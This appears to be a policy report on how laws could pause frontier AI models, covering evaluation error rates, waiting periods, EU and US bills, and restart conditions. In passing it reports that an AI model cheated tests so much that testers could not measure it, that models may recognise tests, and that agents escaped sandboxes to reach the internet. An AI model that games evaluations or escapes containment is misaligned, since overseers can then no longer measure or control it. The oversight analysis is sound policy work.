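The Astra and Sol cases also show that evaluations can be inconclusive, and the law has to specify what happens then. Doubt about Astra's cyber abilities led OpenAI to pause some work in August, but the testers' doubt about safety did not prevent the release. If the law required a pause only after a positive finding, developers would benefit from inconclusive tests, but treating every unclear result as a failure could stop many harmless models.

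### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. The test flags 90 dangerous models and 190 safe ones, so only 90 of the 280 flagged models, or 32 percent, are dangerous. As a formula:

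P(dangerous, given a flag) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first, the share of models that are dangerous. If that share is 1 percent, about 8 percent of the models the test flags will be dangerous; if it is 20 percent, about 69 percent will be. A law that tests only the most capable models will therefore probably produce a smaller share of false alarms than one that tests every model.

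A pause after a single flag may still be worthwhile, because the flag raises the chance of danger from 5 to 32 percent. If a pause reliably prevents the harm, it breaks even on average when the harm would cost a little over three times as much as the pause. A bad cyberattack or an epidemic could easily cost that much. But about two thirds of the developers who had to stop would have had safe models, which matters a great deal for who should pay.

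Requiring a model to fail a second test before it is paused would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous models. Suppose a separate team retests the 280 flagged models with a different test that has the same error rates. It flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 safe ones, so 81 percent of the 100 models that fail both tests are dangerous. However, the two tests together miss 19 of the original 100 dangerous models, compared with 10 after one test. An authority could instead give both tests to every model and pause any that fails either one. It would then miss only one dangerous model in 100, but about 79 percent of its alarms would be false.

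The second test also takes time, and the law has to specify what happens to the model in the meantime. If a retest takes three weeks and work continues, 90 dangerous models stay in training or use for those three weeks. If work stops provisionally, 190 safe models are delayed by three weeks, but most of them avoid a longer pause. A full pause of 12 weeks with no retest would delay the safe models by a total of 2,280 weeks. A three-week provisional stop, followed by 12 more weeks for those that fail again, would delay them by a total of 798 weeks. A provisional stop with a retest therefore looks better than either letting work continue or imposing the full pause immediately, provided that the retest is quick.

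All of this assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. A model that recognizes one test may well recognize the other, and two teams that use the same weak elicitation will miss the same abilities. A second team that scored Sol's existing results by METR's standard method would have arrived at 11.3 hours again. If the errors coincide completely, the second test adds nothing and the figure stays at 32 percent. Evaluators can't easily check how much the errors overlap, because measuring a test's error rates requires a set of models they already know to be dangerous or safe.

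### An outside assessor's judgment

Since no single score is enough to decide whether to pause, a law could let someone weigh all the evidence, including test results, incidents, safeguards and the developer's plans. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations they license, along with evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

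An informal version of this trigger already exists. Before launching GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company then limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Officials acted before the public had access, on the same day that METR published figures for Sol that METR itself did not trust. An assessor can move that fast only if it already has the evidence, because understanding an unfamiliar system from scratch after a warning may take weeks.

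Lack of access is likely to make this trigger fail. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports outside audits but doubts they will have much effect. He expects a company could meet almost any risk-reporting requirement without being candid, and points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law and kept a separate policy. He also says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

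Even a well-informed assessor has to make judgments that others can dispute. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks contested decisions are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He would still have the government make them, because he trusts companies less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how a good assessor could give companies a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and let them move ahead when they had a strong safety case. It calls such a system ideal if well run, but warns that subjective assessments leave more room for malice or incompetence by officials.

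As the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, outsiders may be unable to tell a sound judgment from a bad one.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period avoids such disputes by requiring no finding of danger. Amodei's version grew out of his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he turned this argument into a proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

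Companies already use AI to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human help or understanding, and that successor might do the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it may soon be possible. He wants a rule that sets a limit somewhere between these extremes. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models' capabilities. An agency could extend this period substantially. A summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work are likely.

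The proposal restricts one use of the model, so it is much narrower than a general stop. The wait itself would not prevent a developer from selling access to the new model or using older models to help train another. The National reports that Amodei wants the delay to give researchers more time for safety testing and security.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may lengthen the period later. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, METR had recently found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so even a short restriction affects research help the company already relies on.

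### What the wait would achieve

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that there will be six more generations of models before people lose the ability to stop AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The total delay is then 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards both assumptions as generous to Amodei.

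The second assumption is generous, because a laboratory keeps working with its previous model during the wait. Suppose the old model lets researchers work 1.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one would let them work twice as fast. During a 60-day wait they complete 108 days' worth of unaided research instead of 120. The missing 12 days' worth would take six days at the new speed, so the wait delays them by six days. If the new model would have tripled their speed, the same wait would delay them by 24 days. The rule therefore slows developers most when a new model is much better than the last, which is roughly when extra testing time is most useful.

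Forecasters have tried to estimate the total effect of waiting periods over many model generations. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, his estimates are about two weeks and four weeks. His estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

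These results agree fairly well, but both rest on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they are a poor check on each other. Both also depend on guesses, which nobody can yet confirm, about how much AI will speed up research. When a delay occurs may matter as much as how long it lasts. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Unlike the 14-day rule, that delay happens once, and Anthropic's other research continues throughout.

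### Predictable, but indifferent to danger

A waiting period is predictable for developers and investors, and it spares officials from having to accuse a company of building something dangerous. It also guarantees time for testing. In the example above, a second test and even a third could be done before the restriction ended.

But if 5 percent of the covered models are dangerous, 95 percent of the waits delay safe ones, a larger share than with pauses triggered by a single test. Each wait should cost much less than a full stop because it blocks only one use, but the developer of a harmless model bears that cost every time. A dangerous model also becomes available for research on day 61 unless someone has found the danger by then and has the power to act.

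The rule also has a measurement problem, because it applies to models with "significantly greater" capabilities and someone has to decide which those are. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR's standard score of 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would have put it far ahead. If the rule covered only models that clearly advanced the frontier, Sol's developer could have used the standard score to argue that no wait applied.

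The starting date is also uncertain, because training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and the developer can keep training after it begins to use one of them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights, and could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90 as problems became harder to find in short tests. Training could continue during the wait, partly because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards or legislative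 body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

A hash can show which model existed on which day, but not what staff did with it afterward. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar objection to Anthropic's 14-day rule, which exempts safety work. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and outsiders can't see how it uses the model. A project that teaches a model to find errors in code could plausibly be classed as safety work or not. Embedded evaluators could check the records if they had the access companies have promised.

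Amodei's proposal combines the fixed wait with government testing and a power to block dangerous models. But the agency may also lengthen the wait, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a fixed period removes. If it may add months for a particular model, the developer faces a stop that depends on an official's judgment. If it may lengthen the wait only for all developers and with notice, they can still plan, but the agency would need a separate order to stop a single dangerous model.

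## Who can order a stop, in current law and pending bills

As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States is designed to let officials stop a dangerous AI model. In June the government had to use export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The European Union has a law that lets officials pull a model, but it applies mainly to models already on the market.

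### The European Union

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for overseeing general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

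Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can use this power to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, or to check compliance when a developer's documents are insufficient. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

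If tests of a model raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval first, and although a developer can challenge the measure in the EU courts, suing does not automatically suspend it.

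These powers probably do not extend to a model still in training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, and nobody can withdraw or recall an unreleased model. The position is less clear when a developer keeps training a model that it already sells in Europe, since the Commission might treat a halt as a way of reducing the risk. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer can learn this well before training ends, so the Commission may know about a training run that it has no power to stop.

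The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers more of the development process. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assessing risks during development, deciding in advance what level of risk they would accept, and going ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is a conditional pause, but each developer sets its own criteria and judges whether it has met them. A signatory that broke the commitment would find it harder to show compliance with the Act, but the Commission would still have only its Article 93 powers against the model itself.

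A European order also has limited effect outside Europe. A developer could withdraw its model from the EU and keep training it in Texas and selling it everywhere else.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure and doesn't empower any official to halt development. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California came closer to creating a power to order a stop in 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That bill would have required developers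 to be able to shut their models down completely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not create a power to stop a training run. It requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban, the bill's strictest rule, and brought the law closer to California's.

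Illinois' SB 315 seems to be a law of the same type. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls it and the California and New York laws "closely related State frontier-safety statutes", in a passage about transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. None of those is a power to halt work, but a summary by a federal bill's sponsors isn't conclusive evidence of what the Illinois statute contains.

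A state official who wanted to halt a training run would probably have to ask a court for an injunction under a general law such as public nuisance. Courts developed that doctrine for problems like polluted rivers, and the official would have to persuade a judge to use it to stop a project that had not yet hurt anyone.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require before a stop

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce stop work on a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it was introduced on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

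The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways. The model might give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, 30 separate attacks that each caused $100 million in damage would not qualify, even though the total would be $3 billion.

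The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which oddly leaves open when the harm would occur. If a model can already help a beginner make a dangerous virus, but nobody is likely to try for a year, the risk is arguably present today and the Secretary could act at once. On that reading, "imminent" adds very little. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning and require the harm itself to be close. Developers would have good reason to dispute the definition in the first case, because it determines how early the Secretary can step in.

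The warning may come from an independent verification organization, which every "very large" developer would have to retain for continuing assessments. A developer is very large if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. If the organization determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

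Safeguards are adequate under the bill if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, and the definitions contain no formula for doing so. The bill has a slower process for less urgent problems. The assessor sends a supplemental report to the developer and the Commerce Department within seven days of finding that an earlier assessment no longer holds. The developer has 21 days after receiving the report to give the department a full response.

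The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral, and the bill sets no deadline for a decision. The Secretary can also act without a referral, so smaller developers, which would not need a permanent assessor, could still receive an order if they had a frontier model.

Under the bill, a licensed assessor would be immune from most lawsuits over losses that result from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so people harmed by a model could rarely sue an assessor that had missed the danger. The immunity does not obviously cover revenue that a developer loses because of a mistaken referral, since that is a different kind of loss. An assessor that missed a danger could lose its license, which gives it a reason to be careful. But an assessor worried about being sued would have more to fear from a false alarm than from a missed danger, unless its contract with the developer protected it.

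### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Normally the developer would first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem and to respond. If the Secretary decided that there was no time for this, he or she could issue the order first, with a written explanation of the urgency. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary couldn't issue another one for the same conduct without materially different facts.

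A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times for up to 90 days each. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who has published no methods doesn't have to prepare an assessment, so the rule awkwardly puts an extra requirement on the more open Secretary. A provisional order needs no technical assessment in either case.

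Every order must identify the developer and model, describe what creates the risk, and set out the restrictions and a timetable for complying. It must also state the conditions for lifting the order and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The Secretary may issue an order even if nobody knows of a corrective action. These requirements would address Anthropic's complaint that the June directive came without detailed written support.

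An order can cover all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it can distinguish between people, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could, for example, cut off outside customers while letting 20 safety researchers keep working on an isolated network. An order could also apply only while a named safeguard is missing.

Under Section 8, unless an order provides otherwise, it covers any version made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the named model, and any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. It does not automatically cover a new model that the developer trains from scratch with the same recipe. The Secretary would have to add that model by name.

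The power is also uncertain early in a training run. The bill defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a model at 6 × 10²⁵ operations isn't a frontier model yet, even if the developer plans to reach 2 × 10²⁶. The government could answer that Section 8 covers "development", and that the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started such a run. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that applies the threshold to planned computing.

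### Hearings, courts and penalties

A developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must then hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and may appoint the hearing officer. The developer may see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Section 8 does not define that phrase. In federal contracting, where it is the standard for suspending contractors suspected of wrongdoing, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof.

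No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, unless the developer argues that Section 8 itself or the Secretary's authority under the bill is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington, DC, has exclusive jurisdiction and must set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit, but it has no deadline for a ruling. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. The judge can strike down a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge asks whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

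Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that only just qualifies as very large has revenue of about $4.6 million a day, less than half that maximum. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day and might prefer to pay the penalty rather than stop. The criminal penalties, which include up to 10 years in prison for willful violations, would be harder for it to accept. The Attorney General could also get a court order enforcing the stop without having to prove irreparable harm.

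Section 8 doesn't compensate a developer, whether or not the danger was real. A developer that wins in court can have the order set aside, but it would still bear the loss from the delay unless some other law required the government to pay.

The section would also bar federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block such an attempt. This rule might have prevented the June directive, depending on the government's reasons for it. An agency could still act on another ground, such as espionage, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

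### An imagined case

Suppose a very large developer has released a model that can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, and its assessor finds a reliable way around the safeguards. The assessor concludes on day 0 that the risk is imminent. The Secretary hears briefly from the developer, then bans all use of the model except for safety testing.

| Day | What happens | Time limit under the bill |
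|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assessor makes its determination | None |
| 3 | The assessor refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours after the determination |
| 7 | The Secretary serves a provisional order | None |
| 17 | The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 47 | The Secretary upholds the order | 30 days after the request |
| 50 | The Secretary issues a final order | Day 52, when the provisional order would lapse |
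| 51 | The developer sues | Not specified in Section 8 |
| 61 | The court sets a schedule | 10 days after filing |
| 140 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |

The model stays in use for a week after the assessor's conclusion, and the bill would allow the Secretary to take longer. Once the stop begins, the developer must wait 43 days before it can ask a court to review the evidence. By day 140, the stop has lasted 133 days, two days short of the maximum before a renewal.

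The developer could shorten the process slightly by requesting the hearing on day 7. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 37 and issue any final order within another week. If the developer skipped the hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order soon after day 17, which would allow the developer to sue, but could also wait until day 52. The developer would therefore lose its best chance to see the evidence, with no guarantee that it could sue sooner.

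If the Secretary never issues a final order, the provisional order lapses on day 52, after the developer has lost 45 days, and no court ever rules on whether the evidence justified it. The government might not tell the public about the provisional order, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

Under US constitutional law, the government must normally give a fair hearing before it takes property or shuts down a business, but it can act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a strip mine immediately when it endangered the public. Under that law, the mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. A developer under the FRONTIER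 Act might wait 30 days after its request, plus any time it took to prepare the request.

Evidence about an AI model may well take longer to examine than evidence about a mine. However, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how likely an official is to make a mistake and how much additional procedure would help. Dangerous-capability tests can produce many false alarms, which favors a faster hearing for AI developers. It is unclear whether a developer could raise this argument while a provisional order is in effect, because the bill's exception for constitutional claims concerns the law itself, not the fairness of a particular order.

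### Other proposals in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order developers to use the shutdown methods the bill requires them to maintain. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a graduated response in which officials could slow a model, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the threat. They would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

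This bill would reach fewer models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A very powerful new model might not have that revenue yet. Companies would have 15 days to report incidents, but only those that occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

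Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident because it began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Several of the incidents behind the 2026 pauses also began in testing, so excluding tests would leave out much of the most useful early evidence. A better rule could exempt harmless results inside a test but require a report whenever a model gets out of the test environment.

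Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would require a judge to act first. Politico revealed the draft in October, and Anthropic confirmed circulating it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match the FRONTIER Act's. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

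Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report a dangerous capability to the Commerce Department, as under the FRONTIER Act. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the department could not then stop the model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to stop it, and no other agency could intervene. Companies could pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator paid this way could still worry about losing a valuable client.

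*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after critics said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft. Anthropic had itself received the June directive, so its preference for a judge may reflect both self-interest and experience. Amodei's own November proposal, which relied on a defined administrative process, seems closer to the FRONTIER Act than to his company's draft.

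The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, would impose a pause by statute rather than leave the decision to an official or a judge. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations, and developers could not deploy systems they had not yet released.

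This moratorium would need no evidence about any particular model, so it would be quick to apply and hard to evade by disputing test results. But a developer could do nothing to end it. Its length would depend on how quickly the government hired people and wrote rules, and a President or Senate that disliked the new department could delay both. The ban on fine-tuning could stop developers from fixing dangerous behavior in models already on sale, unless the bill or the new department allowed an exception.

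| Proposal | Who decides | Basis for a stop | What it reaches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment and internal use | In two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, after consultation | Danger of catastrophic harm | Systems offered to outside users | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
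| Draft AEGIS Act | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent danger from listed causes | Release and use | Private draft; Anthropic has promised changes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the law itself | Computing threshold, with no finding of danger | Training, modification and release | In committee in both chambers |

The Senate may produce its own version. The News International reported in October that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were drafting a bill. No text has been published, so it is unclear whether the bill would include a power to order a stop.

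Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking leadership post, so he will have more influence in the new Congress either way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican partner, Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement.

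Their main disagreement seems to be about state laws rather than the stop power. The original bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of November 19 would preserve stricter state laws. The industry has been asking for a single national standard, so this change could reduce companies' support for the bill.

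Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Democrats could pass a bill granting the power to order a stop in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take roughly 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

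### Should an official or a judge act first?

An official can act faster than a court. The June directive led Anthropic to shut off both models within hours. Federal judges sometimes issue temporary restraining orders within a day, but government lawyers first have to turn a technical warning into evidence that a judge can follow. If the evaluations are inconclusive, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge may reasonably ask for more evidence, and the model remains available in the meantime.

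A rough calculation helps show when it is worth letting the Secretary act before a judge does. Suppose a judge needs five days to decide and would catch every mistaken order, 30 percent of the Secretary's orders would be mistaken, and a stop costs the developer $10 million a day. If the Secretary acts first and a court can't intervene for 43 days, as in the imagined case, mistakes cost developers an average of 0.3 × 43 × $10 million = $129 million per order issued. If a judge decides first, developers avoid that cost, but the public faces five more days of danger.

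For a possible harm of $10 billion, the two costs are equal when the daily chance of harm is about 0.26 percent, because 5 × 0.0026 × $10 billion = $130 million. Above that level, the Secretary should act first. If a court could lift a mistaken order after 10 days, the average cost of mistakes would fall to $30 million, and acting first would make sense at a daily chance of 0.06 percent.

These inputs are all invented, and real judges would approve some mistaken orders and refuse some justified ones. But the comparison suggests that the delay before court review matters as much as who acts first. The FRONTIER Act could keep its fast provisional order and require a judge to confirm it within, say, 10 days. Government lawyers would then have time to prepare their evidence while the model was off, and a Secretary could not impose a 45-day stop without court review.

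Whether a judge should approve a stop before it takes effect may also depend on the kind of work. Thousands of people might misuse a released model during the five days a judge needs. A model still in pretraining, on a secure network with no outside users, is much less likely to cause harm in that time. A law could therefore let an official cut off access immediately but require a judge's approval to halt a training run. It would need an exception for models that might be stolen or escape, since OpenAI's agents did their damage from inside a test.

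The risk of abuse is greater when an official acts first. A Secretary could use an order to punish a company that had criticized the administration, or time one to disrupt a launch and help a competitor. The written finding would help expose such abuse, but a provisional order needs only a preliminary basis. Some lawmakers already distrust the Commerce Department's handling of the industry. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a company suspected of supplying restricted chips to China. The department has denied that it breached procedure in its investigation of that company. Even so, a developer whose competitor had friends in the department would have reason to want a judge involved.

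Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a stop requires the Commerce Department to act, and a judge can't do much if it refuses. A Secretary who shared Trump's dislike of restrictions, or who wanted to protect a favored company, could ignore an assessor's referral. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to report regularly to Congress on orders issued, but not on referrals turned down. State attorneys general could sign up to receive referrals, so some of them might learn of the danger. They could sue a developer for breaking its assessment duties, but the bill would not let them order it to stop.

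## How a pause ends

A pause can end when the order expires, when the authority lifts it because the developer has met stated conditions, or when the developer wins approval to continue. A law can combine these. Orders under the FRONTIER Act last 45 or 90 days, but the Secretary must rescind one sooner if the developer meets the order's conditions or the risk passes, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

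These rules lead to much the same result when the evidence is clear, but to different results when it is inconclusive, as METR's evidence was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who has to prove what

If an order expires unless the authority renews it, the authority has to show that the danger remains, and work resumes after an inconclusive retest. The developer can therefore gain by delaying, especially if officials depend on it for access to the model. Suppose that officials have found nothing definite by day 60 of a 90-day order and ask for the training logs. If the developer takes a month to send them, the order expires before officials can review them, and the developer can resume work.

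If the authority lifts the order on stated conditions, the developer has to show that it has met them. This makes sense because the developer knows its own system best and has a strong reason to act quickly. The official who decides has less reason to hurry, since they may lose their job if they release a model that then helps someone attack a hospital, but may face no consequences for holding back a harmless one. The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no deadline for deciding whether a developer has met the conditions, so an order could stay in force until it expires if the Secretary is slow to decide.

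Under an approval rule, the developer can't continue until it has justified doing so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a similar rule, under which developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. At the first limit, the focus would be on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

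| Way out | Who must produce evidence | If the evidence stays unclear | Who may gain by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The authority, to renew | Work resumes | The developer |
| Lifting on conditions | The developer | The pause lasts until the order expires | Competitors, and officials who fear blame |
| Approval | The developer | The pause has no end date | Competitors, and officials who fear blame |

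OpenAI already applies a fast version of the approval rule to itself. Its monitoring system pages staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A company can accept this rule fairly easily when the pause may last only an afternoon, but a developer facing a 90-day stop would resist it much more.

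### Evidence for a restart

The evidence needed for a restart depends on what caused the stop. After a safeguard fails, the developer can repair it, repeat the attack that got through, and try variations. OpenAI similarly turned the failures staff had seen in its long-horizon model into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behavior in real use. Such tests become less informative if the developer trains the model on them, because it may learn to pass them without becoming safer, so an authority could keep some variations secret for the final check.

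Stronger containment needs a similar check. Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. ANI reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain.

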